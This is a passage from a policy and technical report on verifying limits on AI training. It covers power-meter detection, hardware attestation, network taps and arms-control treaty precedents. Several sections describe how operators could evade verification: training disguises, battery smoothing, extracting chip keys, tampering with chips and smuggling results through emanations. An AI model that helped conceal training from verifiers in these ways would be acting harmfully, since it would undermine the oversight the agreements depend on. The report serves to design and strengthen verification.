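The detector's frequency range is a more important limitation. It excludes cycles longer than 3.3 seconds, but the most common cycle at Dominion's site took five seconds, and some H100 jobs have cycles lasting tens of seconds. A five-second cycle might still show up, because it is not a smooth wave and so also produces power at two and three times its basic frequency. To detect much slower cycles, the verifier would have to extend the search to lower frequencies and use pieces longer than 16 seconds.

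The simulations also provide little evidence about small runs. In one test the main run's share of power fell to 20%, and the detector still raised an alarm every time. But the other training and fine-tuning jobs took up the freed share, so the detector may have been responding to them.

### The meter it needs

A meter for this purpose can be quite simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, for the same reason the Texas instrument went wrong. When a cycle takes exactly one second, a reading every second always falls at the same point in the cycle, so the power seems constant.

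Averaging weakens the signal in another way. If a meter averages over τ seconds, the fraction of a wave of frequency f that remains is

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

When power rises and falls once a second, averaging each reading over half a second leaves 64% of the swing. Averaging over a full second removes the swing, because each reading then covers one complete cycle. In the simulation, the detection rate with a one-second average was only 32%, even at 20 readings a second.

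Two readings a second is a bare minimum, and it works partly by luck, because aliasing makes a training cycle of 1.2 a second appear at 0.8, where the detector can find it. But aliasing can also make unrelated signals look like training. Cheerla describes an oscillation of 14.7–14.8 cycles a second from an area full of data centres in Dominion's territory, which lasted about two hours and came from the input stage of backup-power equipment. A meter that took two instantaneous readings a second would show it at 0.7–0.8, in the middle of the search range. Averaging each reading over half a second would cut the oscillation to about 4% of its strength. A meter with a filter that removed fast signals would need at least 3.4 readings a second, which is still easy to achieve.

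### From five minutes to a whole day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a site that never trained a large model would cause

288 × 0.01 ≈ 3

false alarms every day. If they occurred independently, only about one day in eighteen would pass without any. The verifier therefore needs a rule for deciding how many alarms are too many.

Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows by keeping a running total of the evidence. They compare each window's score with 5,000 windows that contain no large training run. If p is the share that scored at least as high, the total is multiplied by

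1 / (2√p).

The total starts at 1, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 1,000. An ordinary window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the total by 0.71. A window that beats all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35, so two such windows in a row are enough to sound the alarm from the starting total. At a compliant site the multiplier averages 1, so the total has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the alarm sounded three times.

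The guarantee depends on errors in different windows being independent, which they may not be at a real site. For example, faulty equipment could produce a steady rhythm for weeks.

The method also works best if monitoring starts when training does, as it did in the simulation. At a compliant site, the multiplier averages 1 but is usually smaller, so the total typically shrinks by about 18% per window. After one compliant day the total would be around 10⁻²⁴, and a training run that started then would take a long time to raise it again. A verifier could reset the total every day, and each meter would then cause about one false alarm every three years, assuming the guarantee holds.

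### Detection under disguise

The simulated operator knew exactly how the detector worked and what its threshold was. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in all, and the detector still found at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. After these tests they added another disguise, which was the most effective and hid 73% of five-minute windows.

The disguise was much less effective over a whole day. Of 200 disguised runs, the combined test caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13%, the evidence did not tend to grow, so this test would not have caught them however long it ran. A more thorough version of the detector, which adds up the evidence from all paths instead of using only the best one, raised detection of this disguise from 28% to 36% of windows. Kimpson and colleagues did not report what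 it would achieve over a day.

This disguise made the model learn less from the same amount of computing, whereas the disguises in the single-GPU experiments slowed the chips down. In small-scale training, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, or 81% more after adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise. At 93%, a 100-day run would take 193 days or need almost twice as many chips.

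That overhead comes from a language model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and nobody knows whether it would be similar at full scale. Extrapolation is risky, since Kimpson and colleagues' formula predicted an overhead of 163% for another disguise, but the measured figure was 267%. They also tried each disguise on its own. An operator with months to prepare could combine several or invent new ones, so 13% is better read as the least a determined operator could achieve.

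### Innocent loads with a regular cycle

The detector responds to a regular cycle in the power draw, which workloads other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including an ordinary program with a repeating cycle, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals and an oscillating power controller. They tested these loads on three classifiers that were more elaborate than the detector and had separated training from inference perfectly. All three flagged each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of cases.

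Better software can't fully solve this. If two loads produce the same power record, any detector must flag them equally often, just as a chip's alarm must sound equally often with and without a perfectly passive listener. A faster meter might distinguish some innocent loads from training, but it couldn't distinguish a run that discards its updates from one that keeps them.

One such load is a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 cycles a second that Kimpson and colleagues measured on a single A100, which came from the card's own power management. The Dominion swings of July 2025, at 0.4 cycles a second, fall in the same range, so an observer could not have told the two apart by frequency alone, but probably could have by size. The controllers on different cards are not synchronised, so their combined swing should grow only with the square root of the number of cards, while the swing from training grows in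 direct proportion. At a site with 10,000 cards, the controllers' rhythm would be about 100 times weaker relative to training than on a single card.

Some inference work may be regular as well. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only process prompts under a steady load, and large batches of evaluations that run overnight or whenever chips are free. They suggest a verifier could list the known rhythms of each site, much as gravitational-wave researchers keep catalogues of interference from their own instruments. The verifier would need site access to compile the list, and would be less able to detect training at the listed frequencies.

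Verification is harder if an agreement allows fine-tuning or training below a threshold, because the detector will pick up that training too. It can't determine how much computation a run has done, and total energy use sets only a loose limit on that amount.

### Smoothing, and meters nearer the chips

When Kimpson and colleagues smoothed out half of the power swing near the training frequency, detection fell by at most two percentage points. When they removed 90–100% of it, detection fell to between 45% and 63% if the smoothing centred on 1.0–1.2 cycles a second. The 300 MW site in the earlier example would have to remove 89% of its swing to satisfy the proposed Texas limit. Rules that protect the grid could therefore push honest operators close to the level of smoothing at which a meter at the grid connection starts to miss training.

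A battery large enough to flatten the load completely would leave the meter nothing to detect. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this but describe two ways to respond. The verifier could install a meter between the battery and the chips, where the swings are still present. Or it could measure the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training to cancel the swings.

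Either response would work well for one large battery that serves a whole building. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier needs many more meters and more intrusive access, and loses much of the advantage of measuring at a distance. Smoothing inside the chip is harder still to get around, because a GPU that holds its own power above a minimum reduces the swing in its supply current, and moving the meter closer does not restore it. The verifier would have to rely on finer details of the current, like those that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded from a single card, or require the operator to switch the feature off for inspections, which an electricity company might object to.

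An agreement can't treat smoothing as a sign of a violation, since the grid operator may require it. The agreement could require data centre operators to declare their smoothing equipment and let the verifier choose where to put the meters.

### No test at a real site

No one has tried the detector on the measured power of a real data centre. The simulated training cycle is based on published measurements, and its creators found that it resembled public power records and matched the experience of data-centre engineers. They could not compare it with data from a whole site, because companies keep such data secret. The simulated inference has weaker support. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made it noisy to give the detector a difficult test, but did not check it against recordings of real servers. If real inference has a regular rhythm, the false-alarm rate could be far higher than 1%.

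Other models of data centres give reason for caution, because a plausible simulation can differ widely from a real building. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how computing sites respond to grid disturbances. Only two compared a standard model with measured events at data centres, and both reported a mismatch. Cheerla found no model of a particular site that had correctly predicted a new event. However, these models describe reactions to faults, not training cycles.

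Power measurements from a single GPU are a poor substitute for measurements of a whole site. On one A100, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because the card had no others to wait for. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) came closer to the scale of a site in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. They recorded the power draw of H100 machines ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, with some jobs running on 16 machines of four GPUs each, and published the data. Those readings are frequent enough for the detector, so researchers could use them to check whether real inference lacks a steady rhythm. But they took the readings from sensors built into the machines, and they calculated the power of a whole site instead of measuring it.

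Kimpson and colleagues plan to test the detector on real training across many GPUs, using an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment. A convincing trial would also need an operator willing to disclose when it was training. Dominion's year of readings does not include that information.

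## Engineering proposals: building verification into the hardware

A power meter may reveal that a site is training a model, but not which model, on what data or with how much total compute. The chips handle all of this information. If they, or equipment attached to them, could report it in a way the operator couldn't falsify, a verifier would not need to infer the work from power use and emanations. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that rival states are unlikely to find an inspectorate they would all trust with their secrets, but might accept a device that confirms that a training run stayed below a limit and reveals nothing else.

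### How attestation works

Attestation relies on a pair of keys. A chip signs data with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the procedure:

1. A security module in the device generates both keys. It keeps the private key and releases the public key to the verifier before any measurements begin.
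2. The device records facts about itself, such as which firmware it has loaded. Ideally it does this in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software cannot read or alter.
3. The security module signs these measurements with the private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature means that the measurements came from that device and that nobody has changed them since.

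*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how to extend this to a training run. Keys in the server's main processor and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, together with a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all the code and data the machine loads later. The operator can give the full logs to an auditor, who can check them against the signatures. As of April 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing records of this kind.

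Verifying a large run also requires adding up the work of thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues propose signed "receipts" that travel with each intermediate result. If three chips perform 4, 5 and 6 × 10²⁰ operations on one set of gradients, the receipt for the combined gradients records 15 × 10²⁰, and the next chip adds its work to that figure. The system can calculate the total for the finished model by tracing the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began. The last receipt only has to show that the total is below the limit.

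The bookkeeping must not count the same work twice when several chips use one result. An operator could also do some of the computing elsewhere and bring in the result disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues consider this an open but probably solvable problem.

Receipts for one run don't prove that there were no others. Ruling out other runs requires compute accounting, with receipts for everything the operator's chips did, including idle time. The verifier must also know about every chip, because an operator could leave some out of its reports.

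Attestation is already partly available. Nvidia sells GPUs with confidential computing, which keeps work inside a trusted execution environment, but as of April 2025 this covered only one server at a time. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, described the available tools as a patchwork. Engineers still had to develop protocols for a whole data centre, and a law or treaty could not require the technology until somebody had written precise standards for it.

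### Locations, clusters and licences

O'Gara and colleagues review three other uses of built-in keys that require less knowledge of the work itself. A chip can prove roughly where it is by signing a reply to a server in a known place. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. An operator who delays the reply only makes the location less certain. The method fails if the owner copies the private key into a chip somewhere else.

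Chips could also be designed to exchange data only within an approved group, which would prevent anyone from assembling a large training cluster without permission. But an operator might get around this by tampering with only a few chips, which could carry averaged gradients between two groups so that the groups train one model together.

An offline licence is a signed file that permits a chip to do a fixed amount of work, after which the chip slows down or stops. The licence names the chip and carries a serial number, so the owner can't use it twice or on another chip. Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors. A licence for AI work would also need a meter and a shut-off mechanism that the owner could not bypass.

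### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". Ideally, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could check the work without relying on the AI chip's own reports. It would sign statements about compliance and could also block forbidden work. If anyone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wiped the keys and, optionally, disabled the chip permanently.

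Data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption, or the operator could alter it on the way to the next chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs and perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so encryption would use about

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

of its capacity. That seems affordable, especially since dedicated circuits could do the work instead.

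The enclosure is harder to build. It has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Bell's engineers had a milder version of this problem with their shielded cipher machine. Chips also fail, and nobody could open the enclosure to replace one. Petrie and Aarne suggest larger enclosures with spare chips inside, but an attacker who broke into one of these would gain access to many chips at once.

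They also estimate that manufacturers might need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a programme that began today would finish between 2030 and 2034.

Retrofitting would be faster, for example by replacing the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, since much of the relevant traffic already passes through it. But an operator could separate an added component from the chip more easily than a built-in one. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, although early versions may have to be less secure. An existing prototype works by measuring power at high resolution, so built-in verification and side channels can be combined.

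### Whether rivals could trust the same chip

A guarantee processor is useful between states only if each believes the others have not hidden a flaw in it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest using a published design, or a new one that the rivals develop together, justifying every choice to each other. States that couldn't cooperate so closely might each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two outputs differed. The processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps built as one enclosure inside another.

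Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on one finished device in every thousand. If an attacker slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 63% for 1,000 devices but only 10% for 100. The tests would then have to recognise the flaw.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that two rival states could both trust a complex chip. Researchers have built a hidden flaw into a chip just by changing the trace impurities that control how its silicon conducts. This adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore recommends that the field give very low priority to making complex chips that both states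 can trust. Joint design would make it harder to hide a flaw in the plans, but one could still be added in the factory.

### Timing tests without a secret key

A verifier could also give a GPU a problem and time the answer. If the chip is busy with hidden work, the answer should arrive late. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested four such problems, designed for the hardest case, in which the operator may have altered all the software, including the GPU's firmware.

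Three of the problems keep the chip calculating. One is a search for an input whose hash, a short number calculated from it, falls below a target. Another is a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed it up. The third uses large matrix multiplications, which occupy the same circuits as AI work. All three took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU.

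Search times are noisy because they depend on luck. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of N attempts has a relative standard error of 1/√N. A verifier would need about 400 attempts to detect a 10% slowdown at two standard errors. The chain of squarings has no such randomness, and its times were much more consistent.

The fourth problem tests memory. The verifier first fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, 60 gigabytes on an H100. Later, at an unpredictable moment, it sends a fresh random number, and the GPU has to calculate a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. An operator who had moved the data to the server's main memory, to make room for a model, would have to fetch it over a slower link. Petrie and Aarne give speeds of about 3,000 gigabytes a second for an H100's own memory and 128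 for that link. A single pass over the data would therefore take

60/3,000 = 0.02 seconds or 60/128 ≈ 0.47 seconds.

Monfared and colleagues measured a gap of more than 0.35 seconds, which made the two cases easy to distinguish. When they ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same chip, it pushed some of the test data out of memory, and the answers came late.

The calculating problems use extra power and slow down legitimate work while they run. The memory test uses little extra power and slows work only a little, but it takes up memory that a large model would need. It would therefore suit chips that should be idle or running only small models better than chips in a busy commercial service.

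These results are an early demonstration. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and did not measure detection or false-alarm rates. During the tests, they ran inference on the GPU, not training. A late answer shows that something else was using the chip, but not what it was. Another GPU of the same model could also answer on time, so the test can't prove which chip did the work.

### Recording network traffic and recomputing samples

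Cankaya's own design leaves the AI chips as they are and records what passes between them and the outside world. Inspectors first make sure that a group of servers can communicate only through monitored cables. Network taps on these cables hash the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. The hashes commit the operator to a record before the operator knows which parts the verifier will check.

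The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching data to an isolated room in its own building. The room contains at least three computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each confirms that the data match the hashes, repeats the declared calculation and checks whether the work was allowed. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree, and both sides can see everything that leaves.

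Repeating AI work to check it requires fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Each party can therefore use an untrusted GPU controlled by a much simpler computer. The simple computer sends the GPU the inputs but withholds the result the operator declared, so the GPU can't just repeat it. The simple computer then compares the GPU's result with the declared one. The only components that both sides must trust are ones without digital logic, such as optical splitters, in which two glass fibres touch and share the light. Inspectors can examine these under a microscope.

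Random checks make the method affordable. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records would fail a check, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch, however many records there are. A site running 200,000 chips for 100 days uses 20 million chip-days. One per cent of that is 200,000 chip-days, far below the 2.9 million needed to reach the illustrative threshold of 10²⁶ operations. So 300 checks without a mismatch would be strong evidence against a violation on that scale, provided that each record represents a similar amount of computing and the records cover everything the chips did.

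The latter condition is much harder to meet. A chip could do undeclared work between declared tasks, and the sample would not include it if the results never crossed a tap. Cankaya would limit this with memory challenges and estimates of how fully the declared work occupied the chips, but both methods need further development.

Training is also harder to record than inference. An inference service can run on separate groups of a few hundred chips that exchange little data with the outside. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange gradients, so either the monitored boundary has to enclose the whole cluster or the taps have to sample much faster links. The engineering firm Amodo Design is investigating whether optical taps can work at those speeds.

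Much of the equipment is already on sale. Deutsche Börse, for example, has used 60 devices to tap and record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. Cankaya has reproduced the exact output of a language model with four billion parameters by imitating the GPU's rounding. But nobody has yet built the complete system, or a hardwired version of the filter that would remove hidden messages from the traffic.

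Cryptography may eventually replace the isolated room. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. One system needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 108 proofs a day, so three GPUs could produce the 300 checks in a day. However, such proofs work with whole numbers and don't yet reproduce the rounding of a real GPU.

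An operator could use emanations to smuggle results past the taps in this design. Cankaya proposes enclosures, radio jamming and power-line filters to limit this. These measures would also hinder a verifier listening with an antenna, but a power meter on the chips' side of the filter should still work.

### Secrets in the operator's hands

The main objection to built-in verification is that it depends on secrets inside hardware that the operator holds. An operator who extracted a chip's private key could sign false reports that the verifier could not tell from real ones. Unlike in the smart-card attacks, the party under inspection has the measuring equipment, and a passive measurement would leave no trace on the chip or its seal. Petrie and Aarne therefore require that the guarantee processor's cryptography not leak secrets through timing or power.

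Makers of confidential-computing chips don't promise this level of protection. According to Monfared and colleagues, Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical and side-channel attacks from what its system defends against. In 2025, researchers showed that physical attacks on such systems could be practical and cheap. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat even today's best enclosures.

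Supporters reply that an operator who wants to stay in the agreement has to cheat without getting caught, and has to do so on many chips. Suppose that cameras, guards and seals gave each act of tampering only a 0.1% chance of discovery. If the chances were independent, an operator who tampered with 5,000 chips would get caught with probability

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

This is a good reply when the verifier wants to limit total computing, because a violation needs thousands of chips. It is much weaker when one or a few chips are enough, as may be true for linking two clusters or stealing a model. It also fails if an attacker finds a flaw that exposes every chip's key without physical access.

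Petrie and Aarne think current trusted execution environments may be good enough for domestic regulation, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. For verification between states, they see these systems as a stopgap that needs support from seals, intelligence agencies and additional sensors.

### The case for staying off the chip

Kimpson, like Gargiulo and Kulp, instead starts with sensors that don't require the verifier to trust the operator's chips. This independence makes the evidence weaker. For instance, the meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated could not count a training run's operations. Cankaya also distrusts the operator's chips but considers even a correct total of operations too coarse for many rules, such as a ban on certain uses of a permitted model.

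| Approach | What the verifier must trust | Use with existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's maker, and the secrecy of keys in the operator's hands | Recent models only |
| FlexHEG | The processor's designers and factories, and the enclosure | Only as a retrofit |
| Timing and memory challenges | Its own timer, and the assumption that the operator has no faster way to answer | Yes |
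| Network recording and recomputation | Its own computer, simple optical parts and the guards | Yes |
| Off-chip power sensor | Its own instrument and the guards | Yes |

The two camps overlap, and Kulp has written papers for both. Petrie and Aarne suggest using power readings to check a chip's other reports, which would make a stolen key less useful. A signed report of clock speed would in turn help tighten the upper bound that a power reading sets on undeclared computing.

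## Treaty precedents and proposals: agreeing the terms of monitoring in advance

A verifier has to install a power meter in someone else's building, and both sides need to know beforehand what will happen after an odd reading. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they agreed to limit their nuclear missiles without admitting inspectors. They relied on observation from a distance, and each promised not to obstruct it.

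### The promise not to interfere or conceal

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. Article XII allowed each country to use its own "national technical means of verification" in ways consistent with international law. Neither could interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. Article V of the SALT I Interim Agreement, which was signed the same day and limited offensive missiles, contains the same rules (text reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent.

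National technical means are satellites, radars and electronic surveillance that operate from outside the other country's territory. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) points out that both countries would have run them even without a treaty. A satellite can photograph a missile silo without leaving any trace there, but the silo's owner can block the view by building a roof over it. The treaties added limits on such countermeasures.

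The word "deliberate" would be difficult to apply to data centres. A battery that smooths a site's power draw may hide a training run even though the owner bought it to satisfy the electricity company. The 1972 agreements partly avoided such disputes by exempting current construction and overhaul practices. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, has a broader rule. In the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Article IX omits "deliberate" and forbids any concealment that impedes verification, with exceptions such as shelters against the weather. This version would probably suit data centres better, because an inspector can measure whether a battery hides the training cycle but can't measure why the owner bought it.

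Observation from a distance also worked because the early treaties limited things that a satellite can count, such as missile silos. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so START I added short-notice inspections of deployed missiles. The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited warheads without defining which ones counted. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side declared a number that the other could not confirm. A ban on "large training runs" would have the same fault, even with good meters, if it didn't specify how to count operations.

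### Missile telemetry

During a test flight, a missile radios telemetry (measurements such as its acceleration) to engineers on the ground. Anyone with a suitable receiver can listen without leaving a trace on the missile. Unlike a chip's power draw, telemetry is a deliberate transmission, so the country testing the missile can encrypt it.

SALT II, signed in 1979, restricted changes to missiles' characteristics, which made telemetry important for verification. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists allowed countries to encrypt telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification". But it didn't specify which data verification required, so the testing country decided for itself what it could encrypt. The US Senate never ratified the treaty. When President Reagan abandoned it in 1986, he cited Soviet encryption of telemetry as one of the violations, according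 to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Article X of START I replaced this judgement with a requirement that the party testing a missile take measurements on board and broadcast all of them. That party could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. After the flight, it had to give the other side tapes of everything it had broadcast.

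The tapes would have been hard to use without an explanation of their format. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an official US commentary, explains that the tester also had to provide the layout of the data, the methods of encoding, and the factors for converting numbers into physical quantities such as acceleration. The tester could choose what to measure, but it always had to supply a profile of the missile's acceleration, based on engineering estimates if it had no measurements. Power recordings also need supporting information, because a verifier can interpret them much better if the operator has declared the programs, number formats and clock speeds.

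The protocol also helped the receiving side check that some tapes were genuine. As a warhead's re-entry vehicle falls through the atmosphere, hot charged gas blocks its radio signals, so the tester could store measurements from this blackout on board and hand them over later. Where possible, the tester also had to broadcast measurements from before and after the blackout, along with some of the stored ones. The other side could then compare the tape with its own recording of the broadcast. A verifier could similarly use an independent power meter to check the readings that chips report about themselves.

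START I left some room for secrecy. Each country could encrypt or encapsulate data on up to eleven test flights a year, and a flight on which it did both counted twice. Even then, it could not encrypt data about how the missile's stages worked. An AI agreement could allow a similar quota of private computing. If a site with 30,000 chips kept 10% of its work private for 100 days, that would be

0.1 × 30,000 × 100 = 300,000 chip-days,

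or about a tenth of the 2.9 million needed to reach the illustrative threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ten such sites working together could reach it, however, so the quota would have to cover the whole country, as START I's did.

New START, which took effect in 2011, required much less telemetry. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reported that in one year, each side agreed to share data from a single launch it had conducted in 2012. The Congressional Research Service attributes the lighter rules partly to the treaty's different limits and partly to reduced suspicion between the two countries.

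### Comparing a warhead with a template

A signature check on a GPU resembles a method researchers have developed for inspecting nuclear warheads. Inspectors may not look inside a warhead, because its design is secret. They can instead record the radiation from a warhead they believe to be genuine and use the recording as a template for checking other warheads. A device called an information barrier hides the measurements and displays only whether they match.

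The method works only if the first warhead, used to make the template, is real. If the owner supplies a fake, other fakes of the same design will match it, and the owner could hand those over for dismantling while keeping the real weapons. More precise radiation measurements would not reveal the problem, because the template itself would be wrong.

Inspectors therefore need evidence of where the first warhead came from. They could choose one at random from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm many of its missiles with fakes, and watch it continuously until they had measured it. Choosing several would give stronger evidence. If a tenth of the deployed warheads were fakes, the chance that three random choices were all fakes would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If only some of the chosen warheads were fakes, their measurements would not match.

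A program's location is much weaker evidence of what it is, because an operator can replace a program in seconds. Inspectors therefore have to be present while the reference program runs on a GPU.

### From an anomaly to a finding

When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) find an anomaly, such as a broken seal, restricted access or a gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material, they ask for an explanation, check the records and measure again. They often find an innocent cause, such as a clerical error.

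If the question remains open, the agency's director general can report it to the Board of Governors, which represents member states. The board decides whether the state has broken its obligations and can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the board can act without proof that material has gone to weapons if the agency is unable to verify that none has.

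Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach. Such rules give states a reason to cooperate with an inquiry. Making refusal a breach would help with power monitoring, where an alarm alone proves little. An operator who refused to let inspectors examine the flagged work would be breaking a clear rule, whatever the chips had been doing.

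The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where the United States and the Soviet Union could discuss ambiguous situations and unintended interference with monitoring. A compute agreement would need a similar forum for cases such as a maintenance crew disconnecting a meter by mistake. Deciding whether a violation has occurred remains "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", according to the Congressional Research Service. A country that suspects a violation can ask for an explanation, change its own forces in response or, in the extreme, leave the treaty.

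AI agreements would need faster procedures than missile treaties. Under START I's original telemetry rules, the tester had 50 days to deliver its tapes, the other side had 45 days to complain about their quality, and the tester had 30 days to answer. The total is

50 + 45 + 30 = 125 days,

by which time a 100-day training run would be over. A power sensor that raises an alarm within seconds is of little use against such a run if the operator can wait four months before explaining.

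### Terms for a monitored data centre

In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the operator owns the site and the verifier installs the monitors. Guards from several countries would watch the site and one another, with tamper-evident cameras and unannounced inspections. The verifier could set a monitor's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles and record the particles' pattern, which would be hard to restore if anyone broke the resin.

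MIRI designed this arrangement mainly to protect network taps, but the same guards and seals could protect a power meter. MIRI estimates that the parts for the whole system would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. The estimate comes from three weeks of research and does not include the guards' wages.

The operator also needs protection from the verifier's equipment, which could contain a hidden microphone or a faster sensor than the agreement allows. Baker and colleagues recommend extensive vetting and limits on what such devices can do. Both sides could agree on a design and build several identical meters. The operator could then take apart a random selection before the verifier installed the rest. START I offers a modest precedent for shared equipment. Its annex, published by the U.S. State Department as *Provision and Installation of Equipment Necessary for and Equipment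 Related to Playback*, required the United States and Russia to give each other the machines needed to play their tapes.

An agreement would also have to specify how much of the cluster each monitor covers. MIRI's proposal compares boundaries around single racks with boundaries around groups of racks. Smaller boundaries reveal more about communication inside the cluster but require more equipment. For power meters, the choice also depends on where the batteries are, because a meter may miss the training cycle if there is a battery between it and the racks. The operator would therefore have to declare its electrical layout and give notice before changing it. START I required similar notice for telemetry. If a tester switched to tapes that needed different playback equipment, it had to demonstrate the tapes and the equipment at least 30 days before the first flight that used them.

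The declaration must also identify which sites will be monitored. Scher and Thiergart would exclude data centres that can't support a large training run, based on inspections and chip counts. But they think a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small sites, because several with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together. At each monitored site, the operator would list its permitted programs and routine activities, including idling and maintenance. Inspectors would then watch the reference recordings being made and return when the list changed.

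The most sensitive terms concern the recordings. Another START I annex, the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, barred each side from publishing the other's telemetry without agreement, but not from studying it. After START I expired in 2009, both countries kept the data they had collected, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI company would have good reason to worry about similar terms, because detailed recordings can reveal a model's design, and the receiving government may be the rival it most wants to keep that design from.

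Stricter terms could require the raw recordings to stay at the site, in the kind of trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose. The cluster would work much like an information barrier for warheads. The parties would still have to agree how long to keep the recordings. Early deletion protects the operator's secrets but prevents the verifier from checking old data with a better detector. As a compromise, the parties could keep the recordings in joint custody for a fixed period and reopen them only with both sides' consent.

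After an alarm, the operator might have a few hours to identify the work and preserve its logs. Inspectors could then check the explanation against the code or re-run part of the work in the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues are wary of monitoring systems that can also enforce the rules, for example by shutting chips down, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. That requirement would prevent one government from using a false alarm to stop a rival's lawful work.

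### Access and consent

A sensor can be non-invasive and still need the operator's consent, depending on where it sits.

| Sensor | Access it needs | Non-invasive? | Possible without the operator's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp on one GPU's supply cable | Open the server and guard the clamp | Yes | Only by entering the building secretly |
| Antenna in the server hall | Enter the hall | Yes | Only by entering the building secretly |
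| Meter on a rack's or building's power input | Enter the electrical rooms | Yes | Only by entering the building secretly |
| Meter at a substation | Use the electricity company's equipment | Yes | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Satellite | None | Yes | Yes |

All five are non-invasive, so a negotiator learns very little from the term. The sensors that provide the most detail about a computation generally need the most access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology, so a government willing to admit inspectors could start sooner than one that insisted on remote monitoring. For example, inspectors could count chips and install cameras now.

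Monitoring may require the state's consent even when it does not require the operator's. In Virginia, Dominion Energy saw the rhythm of a data centre's power use on its own lines without the operator's help. A foreign verifier would need the electricity company's cooperation, and the company would probably need its government's approval.

### The case for unilateral observation

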